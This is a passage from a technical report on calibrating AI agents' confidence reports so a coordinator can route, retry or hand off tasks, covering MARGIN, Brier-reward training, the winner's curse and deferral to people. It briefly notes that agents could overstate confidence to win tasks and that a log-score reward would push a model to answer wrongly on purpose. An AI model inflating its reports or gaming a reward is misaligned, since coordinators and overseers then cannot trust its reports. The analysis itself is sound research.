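As long as the correction curve rises, it keeps one agent's reports in the same order, so that agent's AUROC doesn't change. The gain for a coordinator comes from fitting a separate curve to each agent, because that can change how different agents' reports rank against each other.

### When the kind of task changes

All of these methods assume that future tasks resemble past ones. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the data used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. A correction is based on how often an agent succeeded when it reported 0.9 on past tasks, but on harder tasks the agent may succeed much less often at the same reported confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost calibrated on SWE-bench Lite, so a correction learned there would have changed little and left nearly all of its 37-point overestimate on SWE-bench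 Pro.

Afrin and Shihab measured how often a correction fitted in one domain makes confidence estimates worse in another. Eight models acted as judges, estimating the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight domains from school mathematics to summarising. This gave 448 transfers between domains. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 outcomes from the new domain made it worse in 9%, and it improved the average score about three times as much.

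Each old correction was fitted on only 24 outcomes, and the main judges were small models. But old corrections did not look safer with stronger judges. With four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, transferred Platt scaling did harm in 55% of cases, probably because the judges' raw probabilities were already better and left less to correct.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the coordinator cannot, in general, detect the change without waiting for outcomes. Their proof considers two new workloads on which the agent's reports look identical, but the agent succeeds a quarter of the time on one and three quarters of the time on the other. Without outcomes, the coordinator has to give the same corrected number for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them. The overall success rate may not reveal the change either. An agent could succeed on half of all tasks before and after the change,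 but switch from reporting high confidence on the tasks it completes to reporting high confidence on the tasks it fails.

Methods that learn without correctness labels can also transfer poorly to new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested corrections that use agreement between a model's answers in place of known outcomes. One version, based on token probabilities, had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when it was learned on one mathematics dataset and applied to another.

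A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the rule was to accept an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise to abstain and take a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 because it pushed many scores below the threshold, reducing the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

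### MARGIN, step by step

The natural response is to keep updating the correction as outcomes arrive, as Armstrong does in MARGIN. The coordinator needs only the agents' answers, their stated confidence and, later, whether each answer was correct. The figures here are from the version of 8 October 2026; earlier versions give different ones.

It divides confidence into three equal bands, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. For each agent and band it keeps two running averages, one of accuracy, â, and one of stated confidence, c̄. Both start at the middle of the band. When an outcome y arrives for a report p, the coordinator moves each average 4% of the way towards the new value:

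â ← 0.96 â + 0.04 y

c̄ ← 0.96 c̄ + 0.04 p.

Older outcomes count for gradually less, and the effective memory is about 1/0.04 = 25 outcomes. The correction factor for a confidence band is the agent's accuracy in that band divided by its average stated confidence there (â / c̄). If accuracy is 0.60 and average stated confidence is 0.90, the factor is 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67. The coordinator multiplies new reports in the band by this factor, so 0.90 becomes 0.60 and 0.75 becomes 0.50. It caps corrected values at 1.

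In the running example, B's report of 0.95 falls in the top band, where both averages start at 0.83 and the factor starts at 1. On average, B's corrected report drops to about 0.72 after 25 outcomes and 0.64 after 50. With a memory of 25 outcomes, it keeps fluctuating around the true 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. C's corrected report fluctuates almost as much around 0.70, so if their outcomes are independent, the coordinator will rank B above C roughly 15% of the time, however long the record gets. A longer memory would reduce this noise but make the correction slower to respond to changes in reliability.

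Some bands will have very few outcomes, so MARGIN blends each band's factor with a factor for the agent as a whole. The agent's overall factor is the ratio of its average accuracy to its average stated confidence, with each band weighted by its number of outcomes. With n outcomes in the band, the blended factor is

n / (n + 100) × band factor + 100 / (n + 100) × overall factor.

Suppose an agent has 80 outcomes in the top band, with the same averages as before, 0.60 and 0.90, and only 5 in the middle band, where both averages are 0.50. The overall factor is (80 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.50) / (80 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.50) = 0.68. The blended factor for the middle band is therefore about 0.69, and a report of 0.50 becomes 0.35. Until it has evidence to the contrary, the coordinator treats an agent that overstates its high confidence as also overstating its moderate confidence.

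### Why failures shouldn't count double

It's tempting to react faster to failures than to successes, on the view that overconfidence is the more dangerous error. Armstrong shows that this makes the accuracy estimate wrong even when nothing about the agent or the tasks changes. Suppose the true success rate is 0.6, and the coordinator moves the average by 4% after a success and 8% after a failure. If the average is at the correct value of 0.60, a success raises it by 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016 and a failure lowers it by 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.048. The expected change is

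0.6 × 0.016 − 0.4 × 0.048 = −0.0096,

so the average drifts down. It stops where the expected rise and fall are equal. With true rate θ and learning rates α₊ after success and α₋ after failure, that point is

α₊θ / (α₊θ + α₋(1 − θ)) = 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.032) ≈ 0.43.

The value each estimate settles at equals θ only when the learning rates are equal. With the unequal rates, A, B and C would settle at about 0.67, 0.43 and 0.54. The ranking stays the same, so a coordinator that only picks the best agent might never notice the error, but anyone using the numbers to set a price or a threshold would be badly misled.

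Armstrong also tried unequal rates on real answers to MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with tests that became stricter partway through. Rates of 2% after success and 8% after failure raised the ECE from 0.029 to 0.274.

### What MARGIN achieves

The raw confidence reports were least helpful on BigCodeBench, where the more confident models tended to be less accurate. Across 18 models, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy was −0.692 (95% interval −0.759 to −0.514). When exactly one of two models had solved a problem, the more confident model was right only 42% of the time. After MARGIN's correction, the more confident model was right 63% of the time.

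To test the effect of a change in workload, Armstrong built up a record for nine of the models on one benchmark, then switched them to another without resetting anything. Five other online methods received the same outcomes. Two keep a success rate for each of ten confidence bins, one using the last 200 outcomes and the other giving older outcomes gradually less weight. Two use the agent's overall accuracy over its last 200 outcomes, one to replace the reported confidence and the other to scale it. The fifth adjusts a Platt curve slightly after every outcome. The table gives the ECE after each switch, in points. HumanEval is another set of short Python problems. The third switch goes from science questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to business questions in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The last goes from school mathematics to competition mathematics.

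| Method | HumanEval → BigCodeBench | MBPP → BigCodeBench | MMLU → MMLU-Pro | School → competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.8 | 66.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| MARGIN | 13.0 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.3 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Binning with decay | 28.1 | 25.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Binning, last 200 | 41.1 | 37.9 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Accuracy of last 200, scaling the report | 41.4 | 38.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
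| Accuracy of last 200, replacing the report | 43.5 | 40.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

MARGIN clearly beat all five methods on the two switches to BigCodeBench and four of the five on MMLU-Pro, where the comparison with online Platt scaling was inconclusive. On mathematics, it barely beat online Platt scaling and did not beat the other four. In two further experiments, which kept the same programming problems but made the tests stricter, none of the five comparisons was conclusive.

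Much of the advantage probably comes from MARGIN's short memory. After the switch to BigCodeBench, each model had on average about 130 usable outcomes, so a window of 200 always included some from the old benchmark. When Armstrong lengthened MARGIN's own memory to about 200 outcomes, its ECE on the first switch rose to 47 points, no better than the windowed methods. The bands and the blending contributed much less. A single band did as well as three on both switches to BigCodeBench. Removing the blending made no clear difference there and improved results in both tests with stricter checking. An even shorter memory, of about 12 outcomes, helped on BigCodeBench but hurt in the stricter tests, so no single memory length suits every change.

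Simpler methods do better when there is no earlier record. When all 18 models started fresh on BigCodeBench, four of the five alternatives had a lower ECE than MARGIN, by 3.8 to 9.0 points. One likely reason is that MARGIN starts from the raw report and moves away from it slowly, whereas a windowed method uses the observed success rate as soon as it has any outcomes. On a benchmark where raw reports are off by 73 points, a slow start adds a lot of error. A coordinator could use a plain success rate for a new agent and switch to something like MARGIN later, though Armstrong doesn't test that combination.

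Better calibration also improved the choice of answer. Armstrong weighted each model's answer by that model's confidence and chose the answer with the highest total, again without a record of past results.

| Benchmark | Correct with raw confidence | Correct with MARGIN | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 13.89% | 27.87% | 13.98 (7.90 to 19.97) |
| MBPP | 87.94% | 92.26% | 4.32 (1.87 to 6.96) |
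| HumanEval | 94.51% | 95.33% | 0.82 (−1.13 to 3.04) |

The inconclusive HumanEval result depends on how the coordinator breaks ties. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their text matched almost exactly, and many models reported the same confidence, so raw confidence left the top answer tied on 62% of HumanEval tasks. Armstrong's rule chose the tied answer whose model came first in a fixed list, and that order happened to favour good answers. When ties were broken at random, raw confidence chose correctly only 86.2% of the time and MARGIN's gain became a clear 8.8 points. The gain on BigCodeBench was similar under either rule.

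These gains are over voting with uncorrected confidence, which is a weak baseline on BigCodeBench. Armstrong doesn't claim that the corrected vote beats using only the best model, which would take less compute wherever the coordinator knows which model is best.

### When the coordinator sees only the chosen agent's result

MARGIN's main results assume that the coordinator learns whether every agent's answer was correct. This is realistic when every agent answers and automatic tests check the answers, but not when the coordinator assigns the task to only some agents, because the others produce nothing to check.

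To measure the effect of limited feedback, Armstrong kept full feedback before the switch of benchmark but afterwards updated only the model with the highest corrected confidence on each problem. MARGIN's ECE rose from 13.0 to 46.5 points on the switch from HumanEval to BigCodeBench and from 11.9 to 41.8 on the switch from MBPP. It rose by about 6 points on the question-answering and mathematics switches. The other methods also did worse, and MARGIN still had the lowest ECE of the six on BigCodeBench.

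The size of the increase is unsurprising because the old averages fade slowly. BigCodeBench supplied 144 problems for nine models, so an equal split would have given each model 16 updates, which leave about half of the old average in place (0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52). The ECE covers all nine models' predictions, including those of models that the coordinator had stopped using. Armstrong doesn't report how much the choices themselves got worse.

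For those choices, a record that is too low does more lasting harm than one that is too high, because the agent gets no tasks and so has no chance to correct it. An agent whose record is too high gets the next task, fails more often than expected, and loses its place. Suppose the coordinator in the running example knows the true success rates and therefore always uses A, which brings in an average of 0.80 × $10 − $1.50 = $6.50 per task. If an update then raises B's success rate to 0.90, B would bring in $8.00 per task, but the coordinator has no way of finding out because it only uses A.

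The obvious remedy is exploration, which means occasionally giving a task to an agent that doesn't look like the best choice. Before the update, B's expected net value is 0.60 × $10 − $1.00 = $5.00 per task, so sending a task to B instead of A costs $1.50 in expectation, and sending it to C costs $0.50. If the coordinator diverts 5% of tasks and splits them evenly between B and C, it loses an average of about 5 cents per task across all tasks.

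At this rate, the coordinator learns about B slowly. B gets one task in forty, so 25 new outcomes take 1,000 tasks. Diverting more tasks to B speeds this up but increases the expected loss in performance proportionately. How much to explore therefore depends on how often agents and workloads change, and on how many tasks remain that could benefit from what the coordinator learns.

The coordinator can also run a second agent alongside the chosen one and check both results. An extra attempt by B or C costs $1.00 and adds no risk, because A still does the task. At these prices, an extra attempt is cheaper than diverting a task to B but more expensive than diverting one to C. The calculation changes if a person has to check each result, because checking may then cost more than the attempt.

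Whichever method it uses, the coordinator should pick the exploratory tasks at random. If it tries B only on tasks where B reports high confidence, it doesn't learn how accurate B is when B reports lower confidence. Armstrong names exploration, periodic checks of other agents' answers and statistical adjustment for selective feedback as possible remedies, but tests none of them.

### Training the agent to report better

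Recalibration can't recover information that the reports don't contain, such as which tasks are hard when an agent reports 0.80 on all of them. Training can change the reports themselves, and proper scoring rules are suitable rewards for it.

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract the Brier penalty:

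reward = y − (q − y)².

The reward gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose and report a confidence of 0, even though that forecast would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best report is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. When the reported confidence q equals the chance of success p, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for any honest attempt with a chance of success below about 65%, so on a hard problem the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report 0, which earns a reward of 0.

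Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone, and with a second model trained afterwards to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets | AUROC on six other datasets |
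|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training on correctness alone left the model's confidence uninformative about which answers were right. The Brier reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over the separate predictor was small on HotpotQA, but on new datasets it was larger in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A coordinator would find that difference hardest to make up with a correction. The separate predictor is itself far more powerful than Platt scaling, since it uses the question and the answer as well as a number. The reward mattered much more than the instructions, as asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty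 first lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

But training doesn't remove the problem of changing tasks. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be correct. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the model trained with the Brier reward was no better calibrated than the separate predictor (both had an ECE of 0.10) and was worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. A short round of supervised training beforehand closed that gap, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

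Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, are more sceptical of the Brier penalty. Varying its weight traded accuracy against calibration, with no consistent improvement in both. The model trained with the Brier reward had a higher ECE than an ordinary model on seven of eight benchmarks. But they used the Brier-trained model's stated confidence and measured the ordinary model's confidence with a probe, a small network trained to read the model's internal state, so the different methods may explain part of the difference. Their alternative rewards a wider gap between the probe's confidence at promising and unpromising stages of the same piece of reasoning. It lowered the average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.130 to 0.091 with almost the same accuracy.

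Other work keeps the Brier reward and tries to improve the confidence that goes into it. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence stated during the reasoning to the confidence stated with the answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the tendency of trained models to reuse a few numbers, and finds that fine-tuning on confidence before the reinforcement learning lowers the ECE. These methods train answer confidence, which suits voting. The training by Finlay and colleagues is more relevant to task assignment because it also covers the forecast before the attempt. Its benefits carried over from mathematics to science and trivia questions, although calibration there remained imperfect.

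Training of this kind requires access to the model's weights, so in practice it is up to the developer, while a coordinator can correct the reports of any agent that gives a number. If the developer retrains an agent already in use, a reported confidence of 0.8 may correspond to a different success rate than before. If so, a correction based on the agent's old record will distort its new reports.

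## Assigning a task to the agent most worth trying

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network in which one computer announces a task, idle computers that can do it send in bids, and the announcing computer awards the contract to the bidder it ranks highest. In Smith's example, the computers map vehicle traffic, and a bid lists the bidder's position and sensors but no price or probability of success. Smith leaves how to rank bids to whoever programs the system for a particular task. If a contractor breaks down, the computer that awarded the contract can announce the task again and give it to another bidder.

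A list of capabilities is less useful for choosing between AI agents, because most of them can attempt almost anything and what differs is how often they succeed. Suppose a completed task is worth V to the coordinator, and an agent completes it with probability p at a cost of c per attempt. The expected net value of trying that agent is

V · p − c,

and the coordinator should choose the agent for which this is largest, as long as it is positive. With V = $10, the running example gives:

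| Agent | Net value from true success rate | Net value from reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| B | $5.00 | $8.50 |
| C | $6.00 | $4.50 |

The coordinator picks B based on the reports, expecting $8.50 per task, but gets $5.00 on average, $1.50 less than A would have brought in. B looks better than A only if it reports more than 0.75, so it could overstate its chances by up to 0.15 without changing the choice.

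The same rule holds when the coordinator has a fixed budget for many tasks. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove that the best policy picks the model with the largest estimated quality minus λ times its cost, where λ depends on how tight the budget is. If several models tie, the policy may have to choose among them at random to spend exactly the budget. Dividing the expected net value by V gives p − c/V, so λ corresponds to 1/V, or 0.1 per dollar in the running example. The proof takes the quality estimates as given, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that the policy fails if those estimates are inaccurate.

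### When the order is enough

How accurate the reports need to be depends on what the coordinator is deciding.

| Decision | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|
| Which agent to use, at equal costs | The order of the agents |
| Which agent to use, at unequal costs | The differences between their probabilities |
| Whether to try, or try again | The probability itself |
| Whether to use an agent or a person | The probability itself |
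| Which 20 tasks to send to a person | The order of the tasks |

Suppose all three agents exaggerate in the same way, reporting 0.6 + 0.4p when their true success rate is p. A then reports 0.92, B 0.84 and C 0.88. If every attempt cost $1.00, the coordinator would still choose A and lose nothing. At the actual costs, though, A appears to be worth $7.70 and C $7.80, so the coordinator chooses C and loses $0.50 per task. The exaggeration shrinks A's lead over C from 0.10 to 0.04, which is too small to justify paying A an extra $0.50.

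Adding 0.10 to every report would not change those differences, but it can still cause a mistake when a person is available. Suppose a person charges $3.00 and always succeeds, for a net value of $7.00. A's true net value is only $6.50, but if A reports 0.90, it appears to be $7.50, so the coordinator assigns the task to A instead of the person and loses $0.50.

The decision to try again also depends on the level of the reported confidence. If an attempt costs $1 and success is worth $10, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 0.10. If the true chance after a failure is 0.05 but the agent reports 0.15, the coordinator expects to gain $0.50 and instead loses $0.50 on average, even if it has ranked every agent correctly.

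If a person can check exactly 20 tasks a day and all tasks matter equally, the coordinator can send the 20 with the lowest reported confidence, whatever the actual values are. Recalibration does little for this kind of choice. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested corrections on a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options, and fitting a single temperature raised the AUROC for detecting errors only from 0.766 to 0.780.

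### Why the winning report is usually too high

Choosing the highest report creates a bias of its own. Imagine five agents that each succeed 60% of the time and each report 0.5 or 0.7 at random. Their reports are right on average. But the highest of the five is 0.7 unless all five agents happen to report 0.5, which has a probability of 1/32, so the average winning report is

0.7 − 0.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.69.

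The winner still succeeds only 60% of the time. At a cost of $1.00 per attempt, the coordinator expects a net value of about $5.94 per task but gets $5.00 on average. It doesn't matter which agent the coordinator picks here, because all five are equally good. But the inflated estimate would lead it to choose an agent over, for instance, a person who could do the work for a net value of $5.50.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed more generally that an option picked for having the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their simulation results, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. For example, if one of the five agents is replaced with one that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 0.8 or 1.0 at random,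 the new agent always wins, and its average winning report is 0.90, which matches its success rate.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the bias when a system picks the best-measured of K candidate changes to itself. Without measurement error common to all candidates, the overstatement is

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates (about 1.16 for five, if the values are normally distributed). With σ = 0.10 and only noise, the bias is about 0.12. If half the variance is real, it falls to 0.06. The same analysis gives a correction, which is to keep only the fraction h² of each candidate's distance from the average. If the average report is 0.60 and h² is one half, the coordinator should read a winning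 0.70 as 0.65.

Selection bias can occur even with only one candidate. Suppose an attempt would lose $1.00, and the coordinator's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1.00. The coordinator goes ahead only when the estimate is positive, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, the estimate is too high by $1.53 on average.

Recalibration would fix the five-agent example, because past results would show that reports of 0.5 and 0.7 both correspond to a 60% success rate. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated over its whole record and still be overconfident on the tasks it wins. This can happen when the version of agent A that reports 0.80 on every task, but succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 65% of hard ones, competes with an agent D that has the same costs and reports its true success rate on each kind of task.

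| Kind of task | A's report | A's success rate | D's report | D's success rate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | D |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | A |

If half the tasks are routine, both agents are calibrated and each succeeds 80% of the time overall. But the coordinator always picks the agent less likely to succeed at the task, so its success rate is 77.5%, lower than if it had used either agent for everything. A is assigned only hard tasks, where it reports 0.80 but succeeds 65% of the time. Only D's reports show which tasks are hard. An agent's reports stay calibrated on the tasks it is assigned if the other agents' reports add no information about its chances beyond its own report, but that is unlikely when all the agents are judging the same task.

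If the coordinator corrected A's reports using A's results on the tasks it wins, A's 0.80 would drop to 0.65. D would then win every task, and the success rate would be 80%. To reach the best possible rate of 82.5%, the coordinator needs a separate correction for each kind of task.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing treatments with a statistical model. In its deliberately simple example, the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the treatment it favours has little data behind it, and none of the predicted benefit is real.

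In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in one of their own models, which estimates whether an answer is correct. Among answers it gave 80 to 90% confidence, 92% were right, so the model was underconfident. When the system instead picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidate answers, only 78% of the selected answers in that range were right, so the model was overconfident after selection. Zhuang and colleagues then fitted corrections that accounted for the selection rule, which brought the gap between confidence and accuracy to within 2.7 points in 184 settings. These results concern answer confidence, but a coordinator can apply the same remedy to success forecasts by recording which reports won as well as what the agents reported.

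### Trying a second agent

When an attempt fails and the coordinator can tell, it can try another agent. The second attempt pays if

V · P(second succeeds | first failed) > c₂,

where c₂ is its cost. In the running example, trying B or C second pays if the chance of success is above 0.10, and trying A second pays if it is above 0.15. So if failures are independent and tests can detect them at no cost, the coordinator should be willing to try all three.

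The best agent needn't go first. Whatever the order, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.976, so only the expected cost changes. Putting agent i before agent j costs cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ, and comparing this with the reverse order shows that i should go first if

pᵢ / cᵢ > pⱼ / cⱼ.

Per dollar, C offers 0.70 of a success, B 0.60 and A 0.53. The best order is therefore C, B, A, which is worth

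$6.00 + 0.3 × $5.00 + 0.12 × $6.50 = $8.28.

The reported confidences give the order B, C, A, which is worth $8.18. With fallback, the false reports cost 10 cents per task instead of $1.50, because B's failures no longer leave the task undone.

This estimate depends heavily on whether the two agents' failures are independent. A fails on 20 tasks in 100. If C's failures are unrelated to A's, C will complete 14 of those 20. If the same tasks defeat both agents, C might complete only one. A second attempt by C would then cost $1.00 and bring in $0.50 on average.

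An agent's failure also changes what the coordinator should expect from it on a second attempt. If A succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 65% of hard ones, then seven out of eight of its failures are on hard tasks, and a second attempt succeeds 69% of the time, not 80%. That second attempt is worth $5.38. If C succeeds on 70% of both kinds, trying C is worth $6.00, so the coordinator should switch to C even though A was the better first choice.

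Running two agents at the same time saves waiting but requires paying both. The second agent is worth adding if

V · P(first fails and second succeeds) > c₂.

Adding C to A raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.94. The increase is worth $1.40 and C costs $1.00, so the pair has a net value of $6.90. Adding B as well would be worth only another $0.36. Using A first, and C only if A fails, would have a net value of $7.70, because C would be needed on just one task in five.

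Overconfidence can also lead a coordinator to forgo a useful backup. If B succeeded 95% of the time, adding A would be worth only $0.40, less than its $1.50 cost. At B's true success rate, adding A is worth $3.20. *RACER* (2026) accounts for the possibility of misjudging the top model by selecting a set of models instead of one. It aims for the smallest average set size at which the risk of leaving out every model able to answer stays below a chosen level.

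Without tests, the coordinator has to judge from the first answer whether to try another agent. This requires an estimate of whether that answer is correct, while choosing the first agent requires a forecast of whether it will succeed. Dekoninck and colleagues use both estimates in "cascade routing", which can stop after any answer or move to any other model. It improved performance over the alternatives by up to 8% on RouterBench and 14% on SWE-Bench. The cut-off for stopping also affects accuracy. In *CascadeDebate* (Chang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents deliberate before the system passes a question to a larger model. Adjusting the cut-offs during use raised accuracy by 21 to 52% in relative terms over fixed ones.

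### Agora, an auction without payments

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built a coordinator that assigns work by corrected confidence. A planning model divides a question into steps and merges closely linked ones. Each available agent then rates from 0 to 1 how confident it is of doing a step correctly, and the coordinator corrects the rating twice. A static calibrator, fitted on public benchmarks, applies a logistic curve for that kind of task and then histogram binning. If correctness labels are available during use, an online calibrator applies a further Platt curve and adjusts it after each result. The agent with the highest score does the step:

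score = p^γ − β · cost.

Here p is the corrected confidence, and the cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, this is the expected-value rule divided by V. A smaller γ makes differences between high probabilities count for less. With γ = 0.5, raising p from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.067 to the score, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.020, so an agent with a lower cost can more easily outscore one that is slightly more reliable.

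Zhou and colleagues call this routing rule an auction, but it relies on self-reports and involves no payments. Nothing in it discourages an agent from overstating its confidence to win.

The main tests used β = 0.001, at which cost does little more than break ties. The table compares Agora with the better of the two available models on each benchmark and with a random choice between them. SciCode consists of scientific programming problems, SPIQA of questions about scientific papers with figures, and MathVision of mathematics problems with images. The SPIQA results are the share of answers that a judge model scored at least 0.8.

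| Benchmark | Best single model | Random choice | Agora, raw reports | Agora, corrected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.5% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.1% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode | 44.2% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA | 48.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw reports, Agora did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. On SciCode and MathVision it did no better than choosing at random. Corrected reports put it ahead of the best single model on all five, but the size of the advantage is uncertain on most.

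AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between raw and corrected reports there is a single problem (3.33 points). The single-model score also comes from an outside evaluation. On MMLU-Pro, planning alone raised the score from 68.1% to 70.0%. Adding the auction raised it to 70.7%, but that further gain is within sampling error for 2,000 questions. Reaching 71.9% required telling the online calibrator which answers were correct. On SciCode, the gain over the best single model was 0.2 points. A simpler system that passed questions to the stronger model when the weaker one gave inconsistent answers did better, at 45.4%.

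SPIQA is the most convincing case. Its steps are fixed in advance, so planning can't explain the gain, and the two models have different strengths. Grok found the right material 85.4% of the time against Qwen's 67.3%, while Qwen was better at strict reasoning. Agora sent 81% of the retrieval steps to Grok and about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly harder ones, to Qwen. The static calibrator had also been fitted partly on SPIQA's validation set. For SciCode, its training data included competitive programming but no scientific code, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain there to this mismatch. That fits the earlier evidence that corrections carry over poorly to new kinds of task.

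The published formula for the static calibrator varies by kind of task but not by agent. If the same rising curve corrected every agent's confidence, the correction could hardly change which agent is chosen for a given step. The improvement therefore suggests that the fitted corrections differed between agents.

Other work suggests that a single good model is hard to beat. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) tested selective routing between models at various settings. After correction for multiple comparisons, no setting beat the best single model on GPQA, IFEval or MMLU-Pro, and a favourable result on Omni-MATH was inconclusive (p = 0.09). *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) explains that a router can send many of the best model's failures to a model that gets them right, yet lower overall performance by losing even more tasks that the best model would have completed. For example,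 a router that gains eight tasks this way but loses ten completes two fewer than the best model would alone.

### Handing the task to a person

When a wrong result does damage, the coordinator has to include that damage in the comparison. Suppose an agent has produced an answer that is correct with probability p. Using a correct answer is worth V, using a wrong one costs L, and a person who is always right charges H. Acting on the answer beats asking the person if

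p > 1 − H / (V + L).

With V = $10 and H = $3, the threshold is 0.70 if a wrong answer is merely useless and 0.90 if it causes $20 of damage.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives such thresholds for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, asking about one has a loss of 2, and asking about a clear instruction has a loss of 1. If the instruction must be either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, acting has a lower expected loss than asking when

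20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), or p > 18/19 ≈ 0.947.

Refusing a clear instruction has a loss of 4 and refusing an unsafe one has none, so refusal is best when p is below 0.40. A robot that trusted a report of 0.95 would act. If the true probability were 0.60, its expected loss would be 8.0, compared with 1.4 if it asked.

In text-based tests with three small models, CATWAY's average loss per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an agent with no safeguard. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. However, it needed eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and in two new robot domains it was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons. Derner also found that agreement among ten sampled answers often measured confidence too coarsely. If all ten agree on most instructions and calibration puts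 that vote at, say, 0.93, the robot never acts because its confidence never reaches the required 0.947. A gate based on the vote alone failed in this way for two of six model configurations.

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) shows that the decision to hand on a task depends on how much of the error the stronger model or person could remove, so an agent with a low probability of success should sometimes keep the task. Suppose A has a 0.40 chance of success on each of two tasks, so that trying either is worth $2.50, and a person charges $4.00 per task. Handing over the first task is worth $5.50 if the person succeeds on it 95% of the time, but handing over the second is worth only $0.50 if it is so ambiguous that the person succeeds 45% of the time.

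All of these rules use an estimated probability as if it were exact. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use a cautious lower bound instead. Three models discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities for each option and notes two numbers: the highest average and its lead over the second highest. It then finds the k past questions with the most similar numbers at that round and computes

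bound = share correct − allowance for dissimilarity − √(ln(12/δ) / 2k).

The allowance accounts for the past questions being similar rather than identical. The last term accounts for chance variation in k outcomes. In that term, δ is the accepted probability that the bound is too high. Wang and colleagues set it at 0.03. The 12 is four rounds multiplied by three values of k (128, 256 and 512). The system uses whichever k gives the highest bound. If 97% of the nearest 512 answers were correct and the allowance is 0.02, the bound is 0.97 − 0.02 − 0.076 ≈ 0.87.

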